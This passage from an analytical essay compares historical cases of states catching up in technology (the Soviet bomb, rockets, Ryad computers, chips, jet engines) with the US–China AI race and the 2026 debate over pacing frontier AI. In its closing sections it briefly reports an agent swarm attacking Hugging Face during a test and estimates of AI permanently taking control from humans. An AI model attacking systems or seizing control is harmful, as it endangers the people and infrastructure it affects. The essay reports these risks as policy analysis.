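| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
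| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 | nearly 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | nearly 3 years too late, or more |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 | up to 17 months too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |

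Groves also gave Congress a range of 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard a country tried. The CIA's 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The agency repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

Groves knew more about making a bomb than any other forecaster in the table, but his guess was the furthest off. Gordin explains that Groves knew how little uranium the Soviets had and how badly the war had damaged their industry. Groves was right that these were their main obstacles, but he failed to foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them, by sacrificing the needs of a poor population and seizing factories from Eastern Europe. The physicists came closer because they thought mostly about the physics, which Soviet scientists could handle.

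The CIA had better evidence and dismissed it. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending about 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year, and so much calcium of that purity could only be for making uranium metal. The CIA calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of the metal a month. But pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets didn't have that much uranium, and the analysts trusted the surveys.

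The agency had no agents in the Soviet Union to settle the question, though some local children apparently knew about the project. Ord tells of a Soviet physicist who got lost on his first visit to the project's Moscow laboratory and asked a group of children for directions. One told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb".

Gordin also blames vague questions. Some forecasters meant the first test, others a working reactor or a stockpile, so people who agreed on "five years" could be predicting different events. Many kept saying "five years" as time passed. Forecasts of when China will catch up in AI have the same problem, since they could refer to released models, unreleased models or the ability to run them at scale.

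### How much time did spying save?

To catch up, the Soviets had to know that a bomb was possible, learn how to design one and produce the material for it. Spying helped most with the design.

Hiroshima proved to everyone that a nuclear bomb was possible. Ord thinks this was among the most important secrets, because a government that didn't know it risked spending a fortune on a bomb and ending up with nothing. Soviet scientists had already guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because prominent physicists had stopped publishing. But it took the destruction of Hiroshima to persuade Stalin to spend heavily on one.

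Spies filled the gaps in the design. In March 1943 they revealed that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and produce plutonium, which is much easier to purify than the rare form of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1945 Fuchs described in great detail the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. The first Soviet bomb was almost an exact copy of an American one, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

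The Americans gave some of their secrets away. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, they published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out the most sensitive details. The first edition accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products build up and stop the chain reaction. The second edition omitted this, and Soviet readers who compared the two sentence by sentence realised that the missing passage must be important.

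Historians' estimates of how much time the spies saved range from one to three years. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years. Richard Rhodes, one of his main sources, says two, mainly because the Soviets would otherwise not have learned about plutonium until August 1945. In Holloway's account, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that the spies saved one and a half to three years. The evidence is still changing. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that historians had only just identified another spy, 70 years after the test.

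Spies could not supply the uranium and plutonium the Soviets needed for a bomb. About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the two sites that produced these materials, and only 8 percent to Los Alamos and other research. Stolen research showed the Soviets which plants to build, but they still had to find the ore and build the plants themselves.

### Did authoritarian states build hydrogen bombs faster?

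A two-stage hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off a second, much larger one. Five countries built such a bomb within a decade of their first atomic test, so the time each took allows a rough comparison of regimes. The years in the table are from Ord.

| Country | Regime | First atomic test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | authoritarian | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
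| Britain | democracy | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| Soviet Union | authoritarian | 1949 | 1955 | 6 |
| United States | democracy | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| France | democracy | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |

Some lists date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but the bomb tested that year got most of its energy from fission, as ordinary atomic bombs do. The table gives only years, so each interval could be off by almost a year.

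China went from its first atomic bomb test to its first hydrogen bomb test in an impressive three years, while France took eight. Both countries started in the 1960s, when they knew that others had already succeeded, and China overtook France despite starting four years later. Someone who believes that authoritarian states are better at urgent projects could reasonably cite this comparison.

But five countries are too few to show a general pattern. The two authoritarian states came first and third. If regime type made no difference, they would still do at least that well one time in five. The Soviet Union was slower than Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. The United States was at a disadvantage because nobody had yet shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The intervals also depend on how badly each government wanted the bomb, and a democracy that spends its money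 elsewhere isn't necessarily less capable.

The Soviet figures are more useful as a measure of how quickly a determined state can gain on a leader. The Soviets were four years behind the Americans with the atomic bomb and three years behind with the hydrogen bomb. They took six years to get from the first to the second, compared with seven for the Americans, so the Soviet catch-up ratio was about 1.17. At that pace, a four-year lag would take 24 years to close.

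Soviet scientists developed the hydrogen bomb independently, according to Carnegie Quarterly. So the country kept up with the United States, and even gained a little, without a stolen design. This suggests that an authoritarian follower can keep up even after it runs out of things to copy. It also shows that political pressure doesn't always ruin research. Informers watched the scientists at work, and the physicist Peter Kapitsa lost his place on the project in 1946 after arguing for international cooperation on peaceful uses of atomic energy.

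### Why the monopoly did not give the United States control

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it couldn't make Stalin do what it wanted, partly because it had so few. It had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin knew roughly how many there were because the spy Klaus Fuchs had told him.

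The American government also had no clear plan for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin expected threats, so he took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that he wasn't afraid. In mid-1948, still without a bomb, he blockaded Berlin. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons, but the government never did.

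The monopoly also gave Stalin a reason to end it. In Holloway's account, he thought the American monopoly was more dangerous than the bomb itself, and the obvious solution was to build his own. A country that cannot or will not use its lead may therefore get little from it except a more determined rival. Whether a lead in AI could be more decisive depends on what the AI can do, which a later section discusses.

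### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The Soviets were pursuing a fixed goal. The bomb they tested in 1949 was about as good as the American bomb of July 1945, so by the method Epoch AI uses for AI models, they were still four years behind. That lag hardly mattered, because a four-year-old design could still destroy a city. By contrast, a four-year lag in AI at the end of 2026 would leave China with something like the first version of ChatGPT.

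The Soviet bomb is a better guide to AI dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability than to contests where each side's AI has to outdo the other's. If a model were good enough to shut down a power grid, a rival with an equally good model a year later could shut one down too, unless defences had improved. In a contest between AIs, matching last year's frontier might not be enough.

China also has less room for a sudden expansion than Stalin had. The Soviet bomb project grew from about 50 people in 1943 to hundreds of thousands by the end of the decade. Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of an extraordinary Chinese effort assumes that a similar expansion could happen once the Communist Party grasps what AI can do. But China's AI companies have been competing for years, and most of the chips that a national project would take over are already in use. Most of the Soviet lag came from a delay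 that Hiroshima ended, and there is no sign of a comparable delay in Chinese AI.

Chips are also harder to replace than uranium. The American attempt to corner the uranium supply failed because the ore turned out to be fairly common, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals. Prison labor was enough to dig up poor ore, but it couldn't produce the machines that print advanced chips. Export controls on chips should therefore hold back a determined state for longer than the controls on uranium did. But Bitterfeld suggests that their effect could be misjudged, because analysts who are sure that China is short of chips might dismiss good evidence that it has found more.

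Ord draws a different lesson, about secrecy. He estimates that important ideas reached the Soviets between two months and two years after the Americans or British had them, despite wartime security at Los Alamos. He expects AI secrets to leak about as fast from a laboratory with equally tight security, and thinks secrecy could be even harder in peacetime or in a company. If so, a laboratory shouldn't plan to build powerful AI first and work on safety afterwards, because it would have almost no time before its rivals caught up.

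Ord admits that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful because many spies were communists who helped for ideological reasons. China might find fewer such volunteers, although Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could also motivate people to leak. A rival's chips would also limit how much it could gain from leaked ideas. The Soviets had a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1945 and still needed almost four years to test one.

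## What do rockets, computers, chips and jet engines show?

A determined state can evidently catch up in some technologies but not in others. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit 12 years after the Second World War, but in the 1980s most of its mainframe computers were copies of old American ones. China has more high-speed rail than the rest of the world combined, but its newest airliner uses imported engines.

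The table includes failures and two democratic projects, because the famous successes alone would make central control look better than it is. The lags are rough, because most measure only the time between countries' first working examples and ignore quality and quantity.

| Technology | Position at the start | What the government did | Position later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet rockets | No equivalent in 1946 of Germany's V-2, which first flew in 1942 | Took German rockets and engineers, and ran one national programme | Tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, 15 months before the United States |
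| Chinese high-speed rail | 40 years behind Japan in 2004 | Traded large orders for foreign technology | Ran its own trains at 350 km/h by 2017 |
| Chinese solar panels | About 1 percent of world production in 2000 | Helped many competing firms with loans and land | About half of world production by 2010 |
| Chinese electric cars | Almost none on the road in 2009 | Subsidised buyers and makers | About 70 percent of world production in 2024 |
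| Soviet mainframes | A generation behind IBM in 1967 | Copied IBM and enlisted its allies | Seven to eight years behind in 1985, or about 12 allowing for quality and quantity |
| Soviet chips | A few years behind in the early 1960s | Built a research city and copied American designs | Three to six years behind in 1985, with tiny output |
| Chinese chips | Four years behind Taiwan in 2015 | Invested heavily in chipmakers | At least five years behind in 2025 |
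| Chinese jet engines | About 20 years behind in the late 1980s | Paid for a new fighter engine, and later merged the industry | About 25 years behind around 2010 |
| Apollo (United States) | Ten months behind in putting a person in orbit in 1961 | Gave one agency one goal and a huge budget | Landed on the Moon in 1969 |
| Japanese memory chips | Perhaps two years behind the United States in 1976 | Paid for part of a joint research project | Led the world market by the early 1980s |

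### Rockets and the race to the Moon

In May 1946 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build long-range missiles, much as he had for the atomic bomb. Soviet engineers started with German parts, drawings and specialists, and in October 1948 they flew a copy of the V-2. In August 1957 their R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. Two months later another R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

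This was impressive, but the Soviets weren't chasing a strong leader. Germany had lost the war. The United States had also taken V-2s and many of their designers, but it relied on bombers. It cancelled its main long-range missile project in 1947 and gave the next one top priority only in 1955. A follower's catch-up ratio can be very high when the leader is making little progress. Once the United States tried, it matched the R-7 within 15 months and Sputnik within four.

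Apollo then showed that a democracy could run a crash programme too. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, and a month later President Kennedy proposed landing an astronaut on the Moon by the end of the decade. The United States concentrated its resources on that goal, and NASA's share of federal spending rose to over 4 percent. The Soviet government approved its own Moon landing only in 1964, and scattered its resources among rival design bureaus that competed for money and argued over fuels. Its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights.

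Both projects had a fixed goal, so engineers could plan for years knowing that the distance to the Moon, or to New York, would stay the same. Each also had a single customer who cared far more about success than cost.

### Copying IBM

In computing, Soviet planners had to catch up with a technology that kept advancing. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists devised electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet industry couldn't keep up in quantity or quality. Most Soviet models were also incompatible with each other, so a program written for one usually couldn't be used on another.

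In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes a 1966 Soviet plan for a similar family, called Ryad ("row"), which cited IBM's as an encouraging precedent. By 1969 the Soviet government had decided to copy IBM's design.

This was a reasonable choice. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) called the concept sound because it would avoid expensive design work and let Soviet users run IBM's large stock of software. Time magazine reported that the KGB had evidently smuggled an IBM 360 out of West Germany, but the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that technical documents, some of them openly available, had been more useful than the machines.

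Making the computers was much harder than copying the design. Planners wanted series production by 1970, but in 1967 no Soviet factory was mass-producing integrated circuits or the multilayer boards that hold them. Moscow persuaded five reluctant East European allies to help. By 1973 the programme was at least three years late. The CIA thought Moscow had been counting on 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975 and would probably get a few hundred. One medium-sized model cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, while a roughly comparable IBM model cost $250,000.

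According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the first Ryad computers came into use seven to eight years after the IBM models they copied. Ryad's second generation, which copied IBM's next series, System/370, had the same lag. Soviet engineers had therefore kept pace with IBM but hadn't gained on it, a catch-up ratio of about 1. The CIA added about four years to the lag to account for quantity, quality and value for money.

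In 1980 the CIA predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. The later figure of about 12 years is closer to that forecast than the lag suggested by delivery dates alone.

The Soviet lag in computers probably had causes besides copying. The Elbrus computers weren't IBM copies, but in 1985 the Soviet Union still had no supercomputer to match America's Cray-1 from 1976. The CIA blamed the Soviet system. Planners couldn't respond quickly when a design changed, secrecy made institutes duplicate each other's work, and managers had to meet quotas even if quality suffered. Officials also worried that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

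Most of these problems came from central planning. China's AI companies avoid many of these problems because they buy parts, set prices and compete for customers. The fear of losing control of information is more relevant to China, though its government has combined strict censorship with widespread use of computers.

Soviet industry was better at making a few important machines than many ordinary ones. The CIA estimated that the Soviets built five to ten Elbrus computers a year, about as many as Cray delivered of its much faster supercomputers. But the Soviets hoped to make only 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982. Some of these copied the American PDP-11, and customers around the world already had nearly 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981.

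### Why a design is not enough

In December 1976 a Japanese company handed the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on thin wires. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, since the Japanese equipment worked. The Soviets had also bought a factory for an outdated product, which the Japanese company itself stopped making in 1976.

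Soviet chipmakers faced the same difficulties. By 1985 they were four to six years behind the United States in microprocessors and three to five in memory. The CIA suspected that in 1983 they made 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than companies outside the Communist world, which shipped over 60 million. Low output also slowed their progress, because chipmakers find out which steps cause defects by making chips in huge numbers.

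Chinese chipmakers have done better, but they haven't closed the gap. SMIC began mass-producing 28-nanometre chips in 2015, four years after Taiwan's TSMC. In 2025 its best process still packed transistors less tightly than one TSMC introduced in 2020. Foreign export controls tightened during that decade, so nobody knows how close SMIC would have come with free access to equipment.

Jet engines are hard to catch up on, even though they improve much more slowly than chips. The gas inside a modern engine is hotter than the melting point of its turbine blades, so the blades need special alloys, coatings and internal cooling channels. Taking an engine apart lets someone measure the blades, but it doesn't show how the manufacturer made them reliably. China bought a licence to build Rolls-Royce's Spey engine in 1975 and took until the early 2000s to make it entirely at home.

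In 2016 the Chinese government merged its main jet engine makers into a single company with about 96,000 employees, the closest Chinese precedent for merging AI laboratories by decree. Most new Chinese fighters now use Chinese engines. But when China's C919 airliner entered service seven years after the merger, its engines came from an American-French company, and in 2025 Washington briefly suspended exports of those engines to China. Seven years is a short time in this industry, but the merger still didn't produce results as quickly as people imagine a merger of AI laboratories would.

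### Foreign technology and competing firms

China's best results came in industries where it could buy foreign machines and knowledge. In 2004 its railway ministry, which controlled a huge market, invited foreign train makers to bid on condition that they shared technology with Chinese partners. Several agreed. Top train speeds in Japan and France had risen only from about 210 to 300 km/h in four decades, so the foreign designs didn't become obsolete while Chinese engineers learned from them.

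Chinese solar companies bought their equipment in Europe and the United States and sold most of their early panels abroad, especially in Germany, which subsidised solar power. Chinese banks and local governments supported many firms at once, and plenty failed. The main subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013.

Electric cars gave China a different way to catch up. Its carmakers had never matched foreign petrol engines, but that mattered much less in electric cars. The government subsidised electric cars, favoured Chinese batteries for several years and let Tesla open a factory in Shanghai, which brought business and experience to local suppliers. Dozens of Chinese companies competed for the market.

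Japan had already used a similar mix of state money and competition in its chip research programme of 1976 to 1980. Five rival companies, including NEC and Toshiba, worked together on manufacturing methods, and the government paid about 40 percent of the cost. The companies still competed to sell the resulting chips. By the early 1980s they had most of the world market for the newest memory chips, and in 1986 Japan's total chip sales passed America's.

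Japan's next big project, the fifth-generation computer, was much less successful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding says in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that the project concentrated on huge mainframes while the world was turning to personal computers. A government can choose the wrong target even when its companies are among the best in the world.

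### What separates the successes from the failures?

The next table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why some states caught up. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Target | Supply chain | Main customer | Foreign suppliers | Caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet rockets | fixed | moderate | state | captured technology | yes |
| Apollo | fixed | long | state | hardly needed | yes |
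| Chinese high-speed rail | slow-moving | long | state | open | yes |
| Chinese solar panels | moving | moderate | market | open | yes |
| Chinese electric cars | moving | long | market | open | yes |
| Japanese memory chips | fast-moving | long | market | open | yes |
| Japan's fifth-generation computers | fast-moving | long | state | open | no |
| Soviet mainframes | fast-moving | long | state | restricted | no |
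| Soviet chips | fast-moving | long | state | restricted | no |
| Chinese chips | fast-moving | very long | market | restricted | no |
| Chinese jet engines | slow-moving | long | state | restricted | not yet |

A fixed target helps, but four of the six successes came without one. A long supply chain doesn't rule out success either. Having the state as the main customer worked for rockets and trains, where buyers knew what they wanted, but not for computers, whose uses kept changing.

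Access to foreign suppliers best distinguishes the successes from the failures. No success lacked foreign technology it needed, while four of the five failures faced restrictions on access. The CIA expected that acquiring a complete Western or Japanese factory, or detailed production know-how, could narrow a particular Soviet gap, at least temporarily.

But restrictions may not be the cause. Governments tend to restrict technologies that are militarily important and hard to make, and a follower would struggle with those anyway. Three of the four restricted cases also depend on chips, so the four are closer to two independent failures than to four. The Yerevan factory shows that buying the right equipment doesn't always help.

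### Ding's argument about diffusion

A country that catches up in a technology may still not benefit much from it. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. He argues that diffusion capacity often predicts long-run growth better, and that differences in growth have driven the rise and fall of great powers.

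Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. Electricity is the standard example. Factories gained little from it until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their floors, which took decades and many ordinary engineers. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a 2025 conversation with Kaiser Kuo, Ding sums up the theory by saying that a country's Silicon Valleys matter less than their connections to its Iowa Cities.

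He supports this with cases in which the best inventors didn't win. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became more productive by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but trained too few software engineers, so computers spread more slowly through its economy than through America's.

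The Soviet Union is Ding's clearest example of a country that could innovate but not diffuse. It spent heavily on research, trained many scientists and could achieve a specific mission such as Sputnik. But Ding told Schneider that its planned economy wasn't equipped to computerise at scale. The CIA's early figures for Ryad support him. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was the world's third-largest computer maker, but it had only about 8,500 computers in use, compared with more than 100,000 in the United States.

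Ding thinks China has a milder form of the same problem. He sorted the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into those about innovation and those about diffusion, then averaged each country's ranks.

| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked about two places behind the United States in innovation but 20 behind in diffusion. In a separate index of access to and use of information technology, China came 83rd, 67 places below the United States. Ding also counted universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. China had 29 and the United States had 159.

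These measurements are useful, but they are a weak basis for predictions about AI. Ding had to choose which measures counted as diffusion, and an average of ranks doesn't show how large the differences are. A conference paper is a questionable test of whether a university trains ordinary engineers. The index of information technology dates from 2017. Some of his evidence about slow adoption concerns industrial robots, but China now installs more of them than the rest of the world combined. Ding himself treats high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions, and electric cars and robots now add two more.

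In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He also thinks it leaves out politics. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether democracies and autocracies respond differently to new technologies. Ding replies that decentralised systems may be better at training the engineers a new technology needs, but he leaves this as a question for further research. He describes democratic Japan's universities as rigid and centralised, so democracies aren't always decentralised.

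David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that Japan's failure says much about China. China has about four times America's population, so its economy could equal America's with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. By his figures, Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, and China's is now about 65 percent. Ding's reply is fair about economic leadership, but a large, less efficient country can still afford a very large AI project.

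The most important objection for AI came from Teddy Collins, formerly of DeepMind and the White House, who co-hosted the interview with Schneider. He said software costs almost nothing to copy, so a few skilled people at a few companies might be able to spread AI to nearly everyone. Ding conceded that his estimate of several decades might be "a bit outdated" for software, but he pointed out that fewer than 3 percent of American firms were using or testing machine learning in 2018. By 2026, about a fifth of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. That growth is fast, but adoption is still far from Ding's threshold for widespread diffusion, 50 percent in the median industry.

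Ding says that his argument applies less to military power, where being first can matter more. If he is right about growth, a Chinese project that closed the lag in models within a year wouldn't bring a comparable economic gain for a long time, and the American economy would also be slow to benefit from the country's present lead. But slow economic gains wouldn't offer much protection against a model that is dangerous in the hands of a single government agency.

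### Which cases does AI resemble?

AI models and AI chips have to be placed separately.

| Condition | AI models | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Target | very fast-moving | fast-moving |
| Supply chain | short, apart from the chips | very long |
| Main customer | market | market |
| Foreign suppliers | partly open, through published research, downloadable models and distillation | restricted |

China's work on AI chips continues its earlier attempts to catch up in chipmaking, so those attempts are the closest precedent. They suggest that China will keep improving but won't catch up soon.

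AI models are harder to match with a single case. Like the Ryad computers, many Chinese models draw on a leader's work and stay a fairly steady distance behind. But a Chinese laboratory that learns a new training method can use it without first finding purer metals or building a factory, if it has enough chips. Chinese laboratories also compete for customers, as the country's solar and electric-car companies did. For these reasons, they should be able to follow much more closely than Soviet computer makers did. The Chinese lag in AI is about seven months, compared with over seven years for Soviet computers.

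A national AI project would remove some of that competition. It would make AI more like rockets if the government wanted one definite result, such as a model that could break into a particular kind of computer system. If it wanted the best model in the world, the project would have a single customer and a target that kept advancing, as Soviet computing did.

This is weak evidence. Eleven cases can't separate the effects of four conditions, especially when the person judging the conditions already knows who succeeded. The timescale is also very different from that of AI. In the two cases that began with the shortest lags, Apollo and Japanese memory chips, the follower took about five years to move clearly ahead.

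## What happens to the lead if democracies slow down or AI starts to improve itself?

The Soviet Union got ahead of the United States in rockets while the Americans were making little effort. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American AI companies deliberately develop frontier AI more slowly than they could. The essay started a public argument about this approach, which is called pacing.

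Amodei had two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but would take longer to make each one safe and would let outside evaluators check their work.

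He also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any more. His reasons for not letting them pull ahead, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), are that the Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

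This limit is a problem for Amodei's plan. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, but the lead is only about seven months for released models and perhaps nine inside the laboratories. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he proposes tighter export controls and better security, which he expects to widen the lead over three to five years. These measures would be too slow if dangerous swarms could arrive within one year.

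The remaining time would have to come from an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the two countries could ban particular dangerous uses of AI, but would find it much harder to agree on a general slowdown because each side could gain so much by cheating.

### Replies from Washington, Beijing and commentators

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He later called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

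Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. Anthropic has since done so, delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. But one company's delay doesn't slow the frontier much if its rivals carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans. Nor does one company's delay necessarily shorten the American lead, which depends on the best model from any American laboratory.

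China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily said the aim was "to blunt China's AI advance", but also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would wonder what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting its access to chips. This is a difficulty for Amodei, because the controls that would give America time to slow down also make China less likely to join in.

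Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win in AI either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The plan would require recalling models that turn out to be unsafe, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. However, the leading American companies were keeping their best models closed long before Amodei wrote his essay. Leavy's argument about superintelligence matters more, and it depends on how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down.

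Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he has the opposite complaint, that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A lead on a benchmark matters only if it lets one country do something that the other can't counter. If small leads don't matter much, democracies could safely slow down by more than Amodei allows. He also warns that a very large American lead could provoke Beijing to act, perhaps against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

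### How much ground would a slower America lose?

Parrack thinks the United States has room to pace its AI development, and the first argument for this doesn't depend on China. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months by rushing, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A company that worked more steadily might lose little time, or even finish sooner. This is plausible for a small slowdown, but it can't justify a large one.

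He argues mainly that America's compute gives it room to slow down. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a laboratory can give up 44 percent of its research compute and still work at three-quarters of its former speed. ChinaTalk similarly argues that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so American laboratories would lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests.

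The earlier formula for drafting, in which a follower gains more from copying when it is further behind, can turn this into a rough estimate. Let $v$ be the American pace as a fraction of full speed, and let $g$ be the gap between the two countries, measured in months of full-speed American progress. Chinese laboratories advance at half the full American speed on their own and at $g/14$ by copying, so the gap changes each month by

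$$\frac{dg}{dt} = v - 0.5 - \frac{g}{14}$$

At full speed the gap stays at seven months. The table shows what happens at other speeds.

| American pace | Research compute needed | Gap after one year | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 56% | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Half | 25% | 3 months | none |
| Complete halt | none | China leads by about a month | China keeps pulling ahead |

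The third column is encouraging for supporters of pacing, because even at half speed the United States would still be ahead after a year. ChinaTalk also expects that limiting what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work, would take away "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it.

Parrack is more optimistic, suggesting that an American laboratory could extend its lead by using twice as much compute for research as its Chinese counterpart. That would give it about 1.4 times the speed, which is close to the three-quarters row, where the gap shrinks by half. His claim would be true if Chinese laboratories learned nothing from American ones, but in practice they would gain on a slower leader by copying it, until there was less left to copy.

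Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than pacing. They have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If such a ban stopped American frontier development altogether, the formula implies that China would catch up in about ten months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier forward itself. That seems right, since reaching a level that someone else has already shown to be possible is much easier than going beyond it.

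### Delaying releases instead

American laboratories could also keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is heading in this direction. If laboratories waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and possibly widen it.

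The same formula supports this. Chinese laboratories would be copying from models six months older than before, so the true gap would grow from seven months to about ten in the first year and eventually to 13. But Epoch AI's measure dates models by release, so it would at first show the gap shrinking to about two months. Politicians might panic over this apparent surge just as the policy was starting to work.

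Delaying releases would do less to prevent theft, because a spy could steal a model before its release. It would also do little about the danger that most worries Amodei. A laboratory could still use its unreleased models to build their successors, and outsiders would know less about what those models could do. ChinaTalk accepts that delaying releases isn't really pacing and suggests combining it with limits on compute or automation. American companies would lose some revenue, but their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese laboratories.

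### The AI Futures Project's proposals

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, contains the most detailed plans for pacing. The group proposes four options and would start with the simplest ones.

| Option | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers |
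| Compute shares | Use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish |
| Older research tools | Use only AI models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors |

The group admits that a limit of 1 percent a month is extraordinarily high. It chose the figure by estimating what the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. In its example, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from humans, and careful regulation cuts this to about 40 percent. These figures are the group's illustrative guesses, but they explain why it would use most of the American lead for safety.

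The group puts the lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. That catch-up time is close to the ten months from the formula. The group concludes that slowing down at home can gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. If China were about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

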